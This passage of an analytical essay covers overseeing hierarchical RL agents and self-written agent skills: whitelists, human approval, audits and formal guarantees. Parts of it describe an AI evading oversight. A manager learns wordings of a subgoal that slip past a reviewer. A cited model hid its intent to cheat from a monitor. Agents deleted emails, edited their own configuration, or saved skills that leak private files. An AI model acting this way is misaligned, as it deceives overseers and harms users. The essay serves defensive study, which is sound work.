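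With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and n = 10, C is about 2,071. Total discounted reward can range only from −100 to 100, so the loss can never exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if ε is less than about 0.097. If the manager chooses at every step, C rises to 19,800, and ε has to be below about 0.01.

A whitelist could easily fail this condition because its purpose is to make some behaviours unavailable. If no permitted goal takes the robot near the fire door, ε could be 1, and the bound would be ten times the greatest possible loss. Designers could instead measure the robot's loss against the best *acceptable* policy. The proof only needs matches for the behaviours that the comparison policy chooses, so it should still work if that policy never chooses a forbidden one. The error would then measure how many acceptable behaviours the whitelist removed by accident.

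The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound. Suppose wedging the fire door open shortens a delivery from 200 steps to 180. With γ = 0.99, the value of a delivery at the start of the trip rises from about 0.134 to 0.164. Banning the shortcut therefore reduces the robot's achievable reward by about 18%, which gives it an equally large incentive to find a way round the ban.

Nachum and colleagues also tested several ways of encoding goals with a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through mazes and push blocks. One method used the robot's position as the goal. Outside the simplest tasks, this method worked best, only the researchers' own learned encoding came close, and most of the others made no progress. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict goals to places on a map, since position goals were also the easiest to read.

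In one task, the robot had to push a block through a corridor, and the learned encoding depended more on the block's position than on the robot's. Someone who drew a permitted region in that goal space to restrict where the robot could go would mostly be restricting where the block could go.

### Agents that never stop inventing goals

All these restrictions are harder to maintain if an agent is meant to keep finding new goals. In the position paper *Position* (2026), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue that open-ended AI trades control for creativity. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn from. If the observer stops learning, the system will always produce something later that is harder to predict than what came before.

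A fixed list of subgoals conflicts with this definition of open-endedness. An observer who gave each of ten listed subgoals a 10% chance would never get worse at predicting the next one. The agent could still be open-ended in how it combined the subgoals, because its plans could keep getting longer, but a fixed list gives people less control over combinations than over individual subgoals.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that a restriction may stop working as the agent and its environment change. For example, the delivery robot's whitelist might permit the subgoal "be in the east doorway". If automatic doors were later installed, a robot that reached this subgoal would hold the door open for as long as it stood there.

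The paper supports its case with incidents involving language-model agents built with OpenClaw, a software framework. One agent had been told to ask before acting, but lost that instruction when the system compressed its working memory. It then began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These agents are very different from a manager and worker trained by reinforcement learning, but the incidents are a good argument for enforcing a whitelist in separate code that the agent can't edit.

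URSA suggests that the conflict is less severe when designers forbid states instead of listing permitted goals. The robot could discover any gait that kept it upright. But prohibitions cover only the hazards people have thought of, whereas a whitelist excludes unfamiliar subgoals by default.

Researchers have also been trying to avoid hand-written lists. Dietterich hoped that later work would automate most of what MAXQ required of the programmer, and Sutton wants OaK agents to define all their own subproblems. If such an agent had a whitelist, people would have to keep deciding which of its new subgoals to add.

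## Human approval of new subgoals

If an agent keeps inventing subgoals, the person who maintains its whitelist has to approve or reject each new one. The work this takes and the protection it gives depend on what the person approves.

### Uses, kinds and options

A reviewer could approve each *use* of a subgoal. Whenever the delivery robot's manager chose "be in the east doorway", the robot would wait for her answer. She could take the situation into account, for instance by refusing a subgoal during a fire drill even if she had allowed it that morning. But if the robot made 100 deliveries a day with five subgoals each, she would get 500 requests, which would take her almost an hour and a half at ten seconds each.

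She could save most of this time by approving each new *kind* of subgoal once. If the robot invented one new kind a day, she would spend ten seconds a day on approvals. But she would have to anticipate every situation in which the robot might use the subgoal. Designers would also have to define what counts as a new kind. If the robot treats "be in the east doorway with a trolley" as a case of "be in the east doorway", she will never be asked to approve the version with the trolley.

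With either sort of approval, she still doesn't know how the robot will reach the subgoal. To find out, she would have to approve each learned *option* after the robot has practised it but before the robot uses it at work. She could then see that the robot wedges the fire door open on its way. This might take an hour of test runs for each option, and the robot would need somewhere safe to practise, such as a simulation.

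Designers could combine the three types of approval. The reviewer might approve a kind of subgoal before the robot practises it, approve the finished option before the robot uses it, and approve individual uses only where a mistake would be serious, such as near a fire door.

Director's manager sets a goal every eight steps, so a reviewer would have many goals to approve. If Director controlled a robot at 50 actions a second, a 60-second episode would contain 3,000 actions and 375 goals. At ten seconds per goal, the reviewer would need over an hour to approve them all. The robot also couldn't wait for approval, because each goal would last only 0.16 seconds and a walking robot can't stop mid-stride.

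Approving kinds of goal rather than individual goals doesn't help much if every code counts as a separate kind. Reviewing Director's 16.8 million codes at ten seconds each would take one person over five years without a break, or about 23 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

The reviewer could sort the codes into 1,000 groups and look at one example from each, which would take less than three hours. But each group would contain nearly 17,000 codes on average. If 1% of the codes in a group led to a wedged fire door, she would have to check about 300 randomly chosen codes from that group to have a 95% chance of seeing one that did. Doing that for every group would take more than 800 hours.

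### When an approval expires

A reviewer's approval of a subgoal is valid only while the subgoal keeps its meaning. Suppose she approves "make feature 2 high" after seeing that feature 2 responds to open doorways. If feature 2 is a hidden unit in a network that is still learning, it might respond to any bright gap a month later. The subgoal's label would be the same, but she would be permitting a goal she had never reviewed.

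The meaning of a code can change in the same way. If Director's goal autoencoder keeps learning, the same eight symbols can decode into a different goal vector. The world model also keeps learning, so even an unchanged vector could come to represent a different situation.

Coordinates on a floor plan don't drift like this, but the worker's policy can still change. The worker might learn to go through the fire door because that is the quickest way to the east doorway. The reviewer's approval of the option would then be out of date, even though her approval of the destination would still make sense.

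She could guard against some of these changes by storing examples with each approval. Say she saves 1,000 recorded situations, and the agent counts 200 of them as achieving the subgoal when she approves it. A month later, the agent still accepts 190 of those but accepts 30 others too. It has changed its answer on 40 of the 1,000 situations, or 4%. A rule could send the subgoal back to her whenever this figure passes 1%.

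The comparison should always be with the version she approved. If the agent changed its answer on 0.5% of the situations every day, the difference from the previous day would never reach the 1% threshold, even though up to 30% of the answers could differ from the approved version after two months.

Other events should also trigger a new review:

- The option starts to change something it didn't change before, such as the fire door's position.
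- The robot takes a new route through an area where it could do harm.
- The agent starts using the subgoal in situations unlike those the reviewer saw.
- Someone alters the building, the robot's sensors or the equipment it can use.

Most of these checks could run automatically, so the reviewer would see only the cases they flag. The checks would miss any change that the saved situations and sensors don't cover. No published study seems to have tested such checks as triggers for review on an agent that sets its own subgoals, though one may exist.

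Designers could avoid the problem by freezing whatever the reviewer approves. The robot would use the approved version of an option while a copy kept learning, and would switch to the copy only after the reviewer approved that too. This would slow the improvements expected from continual learning. In an agent like OaK, the option also depends on features that other parts of the agent use, so designers would have to freeze those features or keep old copies of them.

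### Correcting an agent's choice of subgoal

When people have given agents feedback on subgoals, it has mostly been to help them learn faster. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method in which an expert corrects the manager's choices:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, choosing subgoals from a fixed list.
2. The expert checks whether it succeeded. If so, she does nothing more.
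3. If it failed, she names the right subgoal at each point where the agent had to choose one.
4. She then goes through the attempt in order, checking whether the agent reached each subgoal that it chose correctly. At the first one it failed to reach, she gives the right movements. If she comes to a wrongly chosen subgoal before that, she stops.

Le and colleagues assume that checking whether the agent reached a subgoal takes one unit of effort, because the expert only has to look at where the agent ended up. Labelling takes one unit for each subgoal or movement. In a task of 100 movements, divided into ten subgoals of ten movements each, correcting a failed attempt would take at most 30 units: ten for naming the subgoals, ten for checking them and ten for labelling one set of movements. Labelling every movement would take 100. For a task of 10,000 movements divided into 100 subgoals, the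 figures would be 300 and 10,000.

They tested the method in mazes of 16 rooms with lava to avoid. The agent could choose to go to the next room in any of four directions, or to the target if they were in the same room. Its success rate approached 100% in fewer than 1,000 attempts, and it needed much less labelling than an agent without subgoals.

In a second version, the expert only names subgoals, and the worker learns its movements from reward. In the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which has four subgoals, the expert gave roughly one round of subgoal labels per attempt. Because the subgoals always come in the same order, a person could instead write down the sequence once, with a simple test for each subgoal, and a program could supply the labels.

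When an attempt fails, this version also throws away the worker's experience from the first wrong subgoal onwards, so the worker doesn't practise reaching subgoals that the expert rejected. Le and colleagues did this to speed up learning, but it would also be useful for safety.

However, the method has a serious gap as a form of approval, because the expert looks at the subgoals only if the whole attempt fails. If a delivery robot wedged the fire door open and delivered its parcel, the attempt would pass, and nobody would examine how the robot did it. Even when the expert does look, she does so after the robot has acted.

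*MENTOR* (2024) also uses human feedback to train a manager to choose better subgoals. It adjusts how far away the subgoals may be as the worker improves, so that they are neither too easy nor too hard. Here too, the feedback changes what the manager tends to choose but does not let anyone stop it.

### Human feedback on skill discovery

Other researchers have used feedback to influence which skills an agent discovers. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, a person repeatedly sees two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A network learns from these choices to predict how much the person would like any given behaviour. The agent then learns from a combined reward:

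reward = α × predicted human approval + diversity

The diversity term rewards skills that take the agent to different places. The weight α sets how much the person's approval counts. Suppose a skill that avoids a hazard scores 2 for approval and 3 for diversity, and a skill that crosses the hazard scores −2 and 4. If α is 1, the totals are 5 and 2, so the agent favours the safe skill. If α is 0.2, the totals are 3.4 and 3.6, so the hazardous skill scores slightly higher.

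If α is −1, the totals are 1 and 6. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* warns that α must not be negative, because the agent would discover skills "contrary to human values". Even if the reviewer judged every pair carefully, a negative α would mean that the better the network predicted her approval, the more reliably the agent would find behaviour she dislikes. Designers should therefore protect α from accidental changes and check the finished skills against her original choices.

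A second version of the method trains one policy for a range of α values, so users can choose the value while the agent is running. With α at zero, the agent's skills looked much like those of an agent that had never received feedback. An adjustable α is convenient for research, but in a deployed robot, anyone with access to the setting could switch off the effect of the feedback.

To test whether the skills were useful, the researchers trained a manager to combine them to reach goals in a simulated room with four hazardous areas. The manager, which received no information about the hazards, reached 98.5% of its goals with an average safety cost of 6.7. A manager using skills discovered without feedback reached 99.5% with an average safety cost of 12.0. The feedback therefore cut the safety cost by almost half while barely affecting success, but the agent still entered the hazardous areas.

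A reviewer comparing pairs also can't reject both clips. If the robot knocks someone over in one and only brushes against them in the other, she has to prefer the second. Unless she also compares the second clip with safe behaviour, the network learns only that brushing against someone is better than knocking them over, not that it is unacceptable.

*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) replaced the comparisons with labels. The person assigns each clip to a kind of behaviour, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant, which is closer to approving kinds of subgoal. The researchers, who had also developed the earlier method, argue that comparisons become less informative as the number of kinds grows, because each comparison concerns only one of them. In a simulated room where the agent had to learn to visit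 up to 16 sectors, skills trained on labels covered the sectors more evenly than skills trained on comparisons, and the difference was large once there were four or more sectors.

The researchers' labelling tool lets a person add labels for new kinds of behaviour during training, but only up to a maximum set in advance. Once the maximum is reached, the person could still mark an unfamiliar behaviour as irrelevant, but that label would cover both harmless fidgeting and something dangerous, such as wedging a fire door.

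*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work with very few judgements. It takes clips labelled good, neutral or bad and spreads the labels to similar states. It measures similarity with a map, learned from the agent's unlabelled experience, that places states close together if the agent can get quickly from one to the other. It then gives each state a weight between 0 and 2, depending on how near the state is to those with each label, and multiplies the agent's reward for discovering skills by this weight.

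The weight never reaches zero. If a state lies exactly on a bad example and three units away from the nearest neutral and good ones, its weight is about 0.14, so the agent loses most of its reward for going there but can still go. The method also assumes that neighbouring states are usually about equally desirable. That is reasonable for a robot walking towards a hole, but less so for a fire door, which can go from shut to wedged open in a single step.

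In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to explore only to the north. It scored a point for each safe square it visited and lost one for each unsafe square. With 40 labelled clips, it scored 1,333 on average, close to its 1,381 with a hand-written guide. With 20 labels it scored 1,036, and with ten 801, but the results then varied widely between runs. One method without guidance scored −1,426.

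Luan and colleagues attach the labels to states instead of codes, which protects them from some of the drift described above. A state that a person labeled bad stays on the list of bad states whatever the agent learns. But the internal map keeps changing during training, so other states can move toward or away from that example and gain or lose its label without anyone reviewing them.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from the idea that people who want different things often agree about what is unsafe. Their system learns a set of skills from the choices of several types of user. It then freezes the skills and trains a manager to combine them for a new task, using only the task reward, which doesn't include safety. Across six simulated environments, the resulting agents broke the safety rules 2% to 3% as often, on average, as agents trained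 directly on the task reward. In the hardest environment for safety, which had six randomly placed hazards, the figure was 7% to 17%.

Lin and Brown also prove that if every skill is optimal for its type of user, any combination of the skills is safe. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which three harmless subgoals left a trolley holding a fire door open, because in the proof an action's safety depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Letting go of the trolley would count as unsafe in the doorway and safe elsewhere, so an optimal skill would not let go in the doorway. A person who approved "let go of the trolley" by its name alone would not have this guarantee.

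For imperfect skills, they derive a limit:

expected violations ≤ m × δ / K

Here m is the number of skills used in one trip, δ is the most that any skill falls short of its best possible score, and K is the penalty for each violation. With ten skills, a shortfall of 5 and a penalty of 10, the limit is five violations per trip, which isn't very reassuring. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would lower the limit to 0.05 if the shortfall stayed the same, but the researchers used 10 because larger penalties made their agents explore much less.

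| Method | What the person judges | Judgements in the main tests | Judgements from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* | Which of two clips is better | Usually no limit | 1,400, in about an hour |
| Hussonnois and colleagues | What kind of behaviour a clip shows | 1,400 | 400, in about 20 minutes |
| Luan and colleagues | Whether a clip is good, neutral or bad | 40, or 100 with camera images | None |
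| Lin and Brown | Which of two clips is better | 160,000 to 320,000 | None |

In all four papers' main tests, a program supplied the judgements by applying a rule that the researchers had written. The only human judgements came from the researchers, who knew the task and were judging a simulated dot moving around a room. So there is good evidence that feedback can steer skill discovery, but little evidence about how well ordinary reviewers would provide it.

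In all of these methods, the person judges behaviour that the agent has already tried. Her judgement is one influence on what the agent learns next, but she has no veto.

### A veto that blocks and a veto that trains

Designers could give the reviewer a veto by putting a gate between the manager and the worker. If she rejected a subgoal, the worker would never receive it, and the manager would have to choose another. Designers would have to decide whether the manager should also learn from the rejection.

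If the agent doesn't learn from rejections, it will keep proposing the same bad subgoals. This wastes the reviewer's time, but it also gives her accurate information about what the agent values. A robot that asks 30 times a week to wedge the fire door open clearly still places a high value on an open door, and its designers can look for the reason.

Keeping the manager from learning from refusals is difficult, because each refusal delays a delivery and a later delivery is worth less. The manager will gradually learn to avoid proposals that people refuse, even though nobody meant to train it on refusals. To prevent this, designers would have to leave the refused proposals and the resulting delays out of its training data.

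If the manager does learn from rejections, for example through a penalty, it should make fewer bad proposals. But it can also avoid the penalty by finding a subgoal that the reviewer will approve and that still keeps the door open. It might replace "fire door wedged open" with "trolley in the north passage", which has the same effect but sounds harmless.

Suppose there are 100 ways to describe a subgoal that leaves the door open, and the reviewer recognises 95 of them. If the manager picks among them at random and doesn't learn from her answers, she approves 5% of its attempts. If it does learn, it can settle on the five descriptions she misses, and she then approves nearly all of its attempts. Her approval rate would also rise if the manager stopped proposing subgoals that leave the door open, so a rising rate doesn't show that the agent's goals have improved.

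Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a manager and worker, but research on language models that write out their reasoning before they act offers related evidence. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Later work by other researchers is somewhat encouraging, because it found that models have more difficulty hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing it down.

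A manager is in a somewhat similar position, since it has to send a subgoal to direct the worker and so can't leave the record blank. But the worker needs only a signal it can act on, which doesn't have to mean the same thing to a person. Freezing the worker, as Ahuja and colleagues did, would help but wouldn't rule out that difference.

A sensible compromise would be to train the manager on one reviewer's rejections and have a second reviewer, or a sensor on the fire door, check the results without affecting the training. If the first reviewer approved more proposals over time but the door stood open just as often, the designers would know that the manager had learned to evade her review.

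### How carefully people review

Human approval works only if the reviewer pays attention. The best recent figures come from coding agents, which ask users for permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But it means that users rarely have a reason to refuse, which makes it tempting to stop reading the requests.

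In another analysis published that year, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in roughly a fifth of sessions, and experienced users in more than two fifths. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Some had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching for problems instead. That approach may be reasonable for code, where users can undo most mistakes, but it would be a poor way to supervise a robot whose goals change every 0.16 seconds.

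An approval rate can't show how many harmful requests a reviewer would catch. If one in every 1,000 of the delivery robot's requests were harmful, she could approve everything without looking and be right 99.9% of the time. At 500 requests a day, she would let a harmful one through every two days. To measure her attention, designers could plant requests they know are bad. If she caught 12 out of 20, they could estimate that she catches 60%, but with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

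In their skill-discovery study, Hussonnois and colleagues took about three seconds per judgement. They sped up the work by showing each path as a single still picture, and they note that more complicated behaviour would need short videos. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time. They attribute this partly to randomness in both sets of labels, but mainly to cases where the program's hand-written rule didn't match human judgement, such as a path that ended just outside a target area.

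Reviewers' mistakes might not be obvious from an agent's task performance. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of the simulated users' choices, their agents broke the safety rules more often but did their tasks almost as well as before. A company that judged its robot by the number of parcels delivered could easily miss the increase in violations.

A reviewer has limited attention, so it matters which behaviours she sees. Hussonnois and colleagues' system shows her a balanced selection of the behaviours it predicts are relevant. Without this, as few as 2% of the labels for one simulated body went to relevant behaviour. Luan and colleagues' system instead picks the clips least like those already labelled. The balanced selection is better for teaching an agent a known list of skills, but someone looking for dangerous subgoals would learn more from the unfamiliar clips.

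## Auditing discovered options

A reviewer who approves options one at a time sees each of them when it is new. An *option audit* covers every option the agent has, old or new, and compares what each one does with what its record indicates it is for. There seems to be no standard procedure for options that an agent discovered itself, but the ways in which records can mislead suggest one:

1. The inspector lists the options and saves a copy of each, so that they don't change while she works.
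2. She reads each option's record, such as its termination set or cumulant, and writes down what the option is for. She does this before she sees the robot move, because otherwise she might fit her description to its behaviour.
3. She runs the option from many start states, including odd ones, such as a corridor full of boxes.
4. She compares where it ends with her description.
5. She checks what else it changes on the way.
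6. She looks for options that duplicate each other and options that the manager never uses.
7. She repeats the audit after the agent has learned more.

Suppose an option's record gives the east doorway as its goal, and the robot ends there in 96 of 100 runs. In 30 of those 100 runs, however, the fire door was shut at the start and open at the end. People could have opened it, so the inspector has the robot make the same 100 trips without the option. If the door opens on only two of them, the option is probably responsible.

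*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to language-model agents, which can save procedures as reusable "skills". It runs each task once with a skill and once without, then looks for differences, including files that the agent changes only when it has the skill. In one case, the agent stopped after the skill's last step, "commit and document", but went on to check its work when it didn't have the skill. Because each task is run only once under each condition, some of the differences could be due to chance.

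### Reading subgoals off a map

In MODAC, a system by Veeriah and colleagues, a manager chooses between options and primitive actions. It is a good case to audit because each option has its own recorded subgoal. One network gives the option a reward for every action in every state, and another determines where the option stops. The option's policy learns to maximize this reward. Meta-gradients adjust both networks to improve the agent's performance on a range of training tasks. An auditor therefore knows where to find the subgoal, but it is recorded only as the weights of the two neural networks.

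Veeriah and colleagues inferred the subgoals from the options' behaviour instead. In a four-room gridworld, they drew arrows showing which way each option would move the agent from each cell, and circled where the arrows led. The training tasks had goals in three of the rooms. Three of the four options each led to a different one of these rooms, wherever the agent started. The fourth led to one of two rooms, depending on the start, and looked redundant. Towards the end of training, the manager chose only three of the options often.

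These maps cover the whole gridworld, so they show thoroughly where the options go. But they are drawn only from the options' behaviour, so they couldn't reveal an option that failed to pursue its recorded subgoal. In a world this small, an inspector could check for this by calculating the best policy for the recorded rewards and stopping rule, drawing it as a second set of arrows, and looking for cells where the two maps differ.

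The results also depend on how many options the designers ask for. When Veeriah and colleagues asked for two, one of them led to either of two rooms, depending on where the agent started. Someone who tested that option from only one room would have labelled it wrongly. When they asked for eight, five led to rooms with training goals, two mostly moved left, and one had no clear subgoal. The researchers suspect that those five had clearer subgoals because the manager picked them more often during training.

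Rarely used options may be the hardest to predict, and a change of manager can bring them back into use. Veeriah and colleagues froze the trained options and gave them to a new manager that started from random settings, so it had not yet learned to avoid the poor ones. An operator replacing a delivery robot's manager could remove poor options beforehand. Before removing apparent duplicates, the inspector should compare their routes, since two options that end in the same place can do different things on the way.

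Maps with an arrow for every state aren't possible in larger worlds. Veeriah and colleagues also trained MODAC in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments, with a new maze layout for every attempt. There, they instead plotted sample paths on an overhead view of the maze, using position data that the agent didn't receive. Two options that started from the same place explored very different parts of the maze. When one of them brought the goal into view, the agent went straight to it.

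An inspector who had seen only runs in which the goal stayed out of sight might have labelled that option "explore the maze" and missed that it also approaches the goal. A few sample paths can show that the options differ, but not what each one is for.

The paths also show that an audit of options would miss the agent's primitive actions. In the DeepMind Lab tests, the manager chose an option in about 64% of its decisions and a primitive action in the rest. Because an option lasted about 12 steps on average, options controlled more than 95% of the agent's steps. But the manager often switched to primitive actions for the last stretch before the goal, which for a delivery robot could be when it is closest to the person receiving the parcel.

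### How much 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the inspector runs an option 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

At a failure rate of 1%, an option that the robot uses 100 times a day would still fail about once a day. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 uses would require about 30,000 runs without a failure. At 12 seconds each, 300 runs take an hour and 30,000 take 100 hours.

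The runs also have to be independent. If the robot always does the same thing from a given start state, 300 runs from ten start states amount to only ten tests. Even if the robot passes all ten, its failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The limit applies only to start states like those she tested. Suppose the fire door is already open at the start of 2% of real trips, and the option always fails then. If she never tested that case, the option could pass all 300 of her runs and still fail about 200 times in 10,000 uses.

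Auditing many options makes it more likely that a faulty one passes by chance. An option that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without failing. If the robot has 20 such options, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

### Choosing what reviewers watch

An inspector can't watch thousands of runs, so they might use a method that picks out a few informative ones. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counts 29 on summarising policies. One of the methods, HIGHLIGHTS, uses the agent's value estimates to find states where its choice of action matters a lot, then shows people short clips of what happened before, during and after each one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also tries to make the clips different from one another.

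If a wrong turn at the stairs would greatly reduce the robot's expected reward, HIGHLIGHTS will probably include the stairs. But it could leave out a side effect that doesn't affect expected reward, such as frightening someone in the corridor. To catch such side effects, the inspector would need to add clips chosen by a different rule, such as every run in which a door changed position.

Another method in the survey summarises a policy as a set of landmarks the agent tries to reach and the order in which it must reach them. If an option's record mentioned only the east doorway but its landmarks included the fire door, the inspector would know to check the fire door. Only two of the 29 papers compare one policy with another, although this would help her most when she repeats an audit. She could concentrate on states where the new version of an option behaves differently from the one she checked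 before.

### Proofs instead of samples

Designers can sometimes calculate how reliable a sequence of behaviours will be by checking its parts. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) divides a task among subsystems, which work much like options. Each subsystem has a required probability of success and a set of states in which it may start, called entry conditions. Its reliability is measured from its worst entry condition instead of averaged across all of them. If an option succeeds 99.9% of the time from nine doorways and 60% from a tenth, its average is about 96%, but it counts as 60% reliable.

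A high-level model then combines these worst cases into a prediction for the whole task. If the robot needs four options in a row, and each succeeds at least 99% of the time from anywhere the previous one might leave the robot, it will complete the trip at least 96% of the time. A 99% success rate for the trip would require each option to succeed about 99.75% of the time. During training, the system uses the subsystems' measured performance to revise the requirements for each one. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) also covers reusing subsystems in new tasks.

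The prediction follows mathematically from the success rates, but the system has to estimate those rates, so the limits on sampling still matter. The prediction also covers only whether each part succeeds at its subtask. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) covers more of what happens on the way. It divides an environment into rooms, with a separate policy for each exit from a room. Each policy has to reach its exit while avoiding a set of unsafe states, and a planner chooses which exits to take.

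In all this work, people specify the subtasks. An option that an agent discovered has no such specification, but the inspector could use the description she wrote at the start of her audit. "Ends in the east doorway at least 99% of the time and never moves the fire door" is precise enough to check. A proof would hold only for the model of the building used in it. If that model left out the fire door, the inspector would learn nothing from the proof about what the option does to the door.

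### The manager between the options

MODAC gives the task to the manager but not to the options, because Veeriah and colleagues wanted the options to be useful for many tasks. An inspector could therefore understand every option and still not know what the manager would use them for. A manager affected by goal misgeneralization could use well-behaved options to pursue the wrong goal.

The manager also determines where options start, because MODAC's options have no fixed initiation set. The inspector can sample start states from a log of past trips, but the log may stop being representative when the manager changes. She would then have to repeat the audit even if the options were frozen.

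Testing options in pairs would catch some problems that testing them individually misses. With 20 options there are 380 ordered pairs, so an hour of testing for each pair would take 380 hours. The auditor could save time by testing only the pairs that the manager uses and blocking the rest until someone has tested them. But she could still miss a plan of three or more steps, such as using a trolley to hold the fire door open.

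*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) trained skills for working with digits into language models' weights. Tested alone, 70 of the 72 skills would have passed, but every ordered pair interfered when a model had to apply both skills in one call, even when it was told which skills to use and in what order. The researchers suggest testing pairs in both orders, using separate calls for any pair that fails or hasn't been tested, and retesting skills that were trained alongside one that has since been replaced. They caution that most agents store skills as text or code, so the results are a reason to run such tests on those agents but don't show how the tests would turn out.

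### After something goes wrong

The inspector can also use recorded goals to investigate a failure. Hafner and colleagues say that Director doesn't directly address safety, but that decoding its goals into images provides some transparency. This may let people audit failures afterwards and, in some situations, intervene, if a person or an automated observer can monitor the goals.

After a failure, an investigator has time to study goals that changed too quickly to review live. Suppose the robot knocks over a shelf 40 seconds into an episode. With a new goal every 0.16 seconds, as in the earlier example, the investigator would have 250 goals to study. She could work backwards from the accident to see whether the manager had set a goal beyond the shelf, which would point to a fault in the manager, or a harmless goal that the worker pursued badly, which would point to a fault in the worker.

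For this to work, the robot has to save its goal vectors along with the version of the image decoder in use at the time. Intervening while the robot is running would probably require an automated observer, whose designers would have to specify which goals to stop.

### Skills written in English and code

Language-model agents that write their own skills are a useful comparison because people can read those skills. A skill is usually a file of English instructions, sometimes with code. The agent reads the same file when it uses the skill, so an inspector doesn't need a decoder. Audits have still found problems that reading the files alone would not reveal.

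Agents may hardly use what they have learned. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems that build libraries for solving mathematics problems. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, which are small proved results meant for reuse. In its published logs of successful solutions, only one lemma appeared word for word in a second solution. TroVE reused its learned functions in correct solutions only three times in 3,201 questions. When the researchers prevented TroVE from reusing anything, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

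Both systems' designers had reported better scores and credited the libraries. The logs cover only final, successful attempts, so they could miss some reuse, and LEGO-Prover's lemmas might have helped as examples. But *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) also looked for this looser kind of reuse and concluded that the lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. A rise in an agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it uses its skills, so the inspector should count uses directly, as Veeriah and colleagues did. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, cites a benchmark in which skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered success rates by an average of 1.3 percentage points compared with having no skills.

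Unsafe skills are a more serious problem. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to send local settings files to an outside address whenever a certain event occurs, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone makes an ordinary request to set up a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends out that person's private settings as well.

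The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for writing skills. They checked separately whether the agent wrote an unsafe skill, later retrieved it, and then caused harm. They cleared everything except the skill library between tasks, so any lasting change had to come from the library. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into a new session that contained only harmless requests. Because an unsafe skill doesn't always lead to harm, an inspector has to run the agent as well as read its files.

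Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious by design, and all the agents used the same underlying model, so these results don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. However, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless experience. The study tracked them for up to 800 learning steps, and a deployed agent could go on learning for much longer. Audits are therefore worth repeating even if nobody has tried to mislead the agent.

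Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard that checks skills twice. When an agent writes a skill, one component looks for unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them, without adding anything. When the agent later searches for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk, and it retires skills that have been involved in too much harm. In tests with one of the agents, the safeguard reduced the share of tasks with harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. This kind of editing would not work on a discovered option, because its policy is not written as text.

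Duplicate skills cause trouble even when every skill works. *SkillSeam* (Kang, 2026) introduced one fault at a time into an orderly collection of skills. In one test, an agent with a skill for recording expenses and an unrelated skill always chose the expenses skill first. When Kang replaced the unrelated skill with a near-copy of the expenses skill under a different name, the agent chose the copy first in 15 of 32 requests. In another test, vague descriptions of when to use each skill raised the number of conflicts from 3 to 30 in 32 tasks, but accuracy fell by only about three percentage points, so someone who looked only at task results would hardly have noticed.

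Software can do some of this checking. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, built a tool that looks for rarely used skills, duplicates, mismatched inputs and outputs, frequent failures, and skills with no test of their results. It follows fixed rules, so it needs almost no calls to a language model. They tested it on skills curated by people, adding deliberately damaged copies to make larger libraries, so it may work less well on skills that agents write. Similar rules could flag unused or duplicate options, but they would miss any harm that nobody has written a rule for.

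Even a thorough audit of readable skills can run each one only a few times. *StructureClaw* (2026), a system for structural engineering, had 43 skills, and its developers prepared one ordinary request for each and another with missing information, an ambiguity or a task beyond the skill's limits. The most common main weakness, found in 15 skills, was how the skill handled failures. Two requests are enough to expose a gap in written instructions, but two runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 78%. The developers could partly make up for this by reading the instructions, but an inspector can't read an option's policy in the same way.

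*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) has agents test new skills before adding them to the library. Skills that come with code can have their own tests, while skills made up only of text get weaker checks, such as comparison with the attempt that produced them. A skill that is easy to read may therefore still be hard to test. *SkillLens* (2026), which presents a tool for finding and fixing faulty skills, notes that manual diagnosis is manageable for a small library but becomes much less efficient as the library grows.
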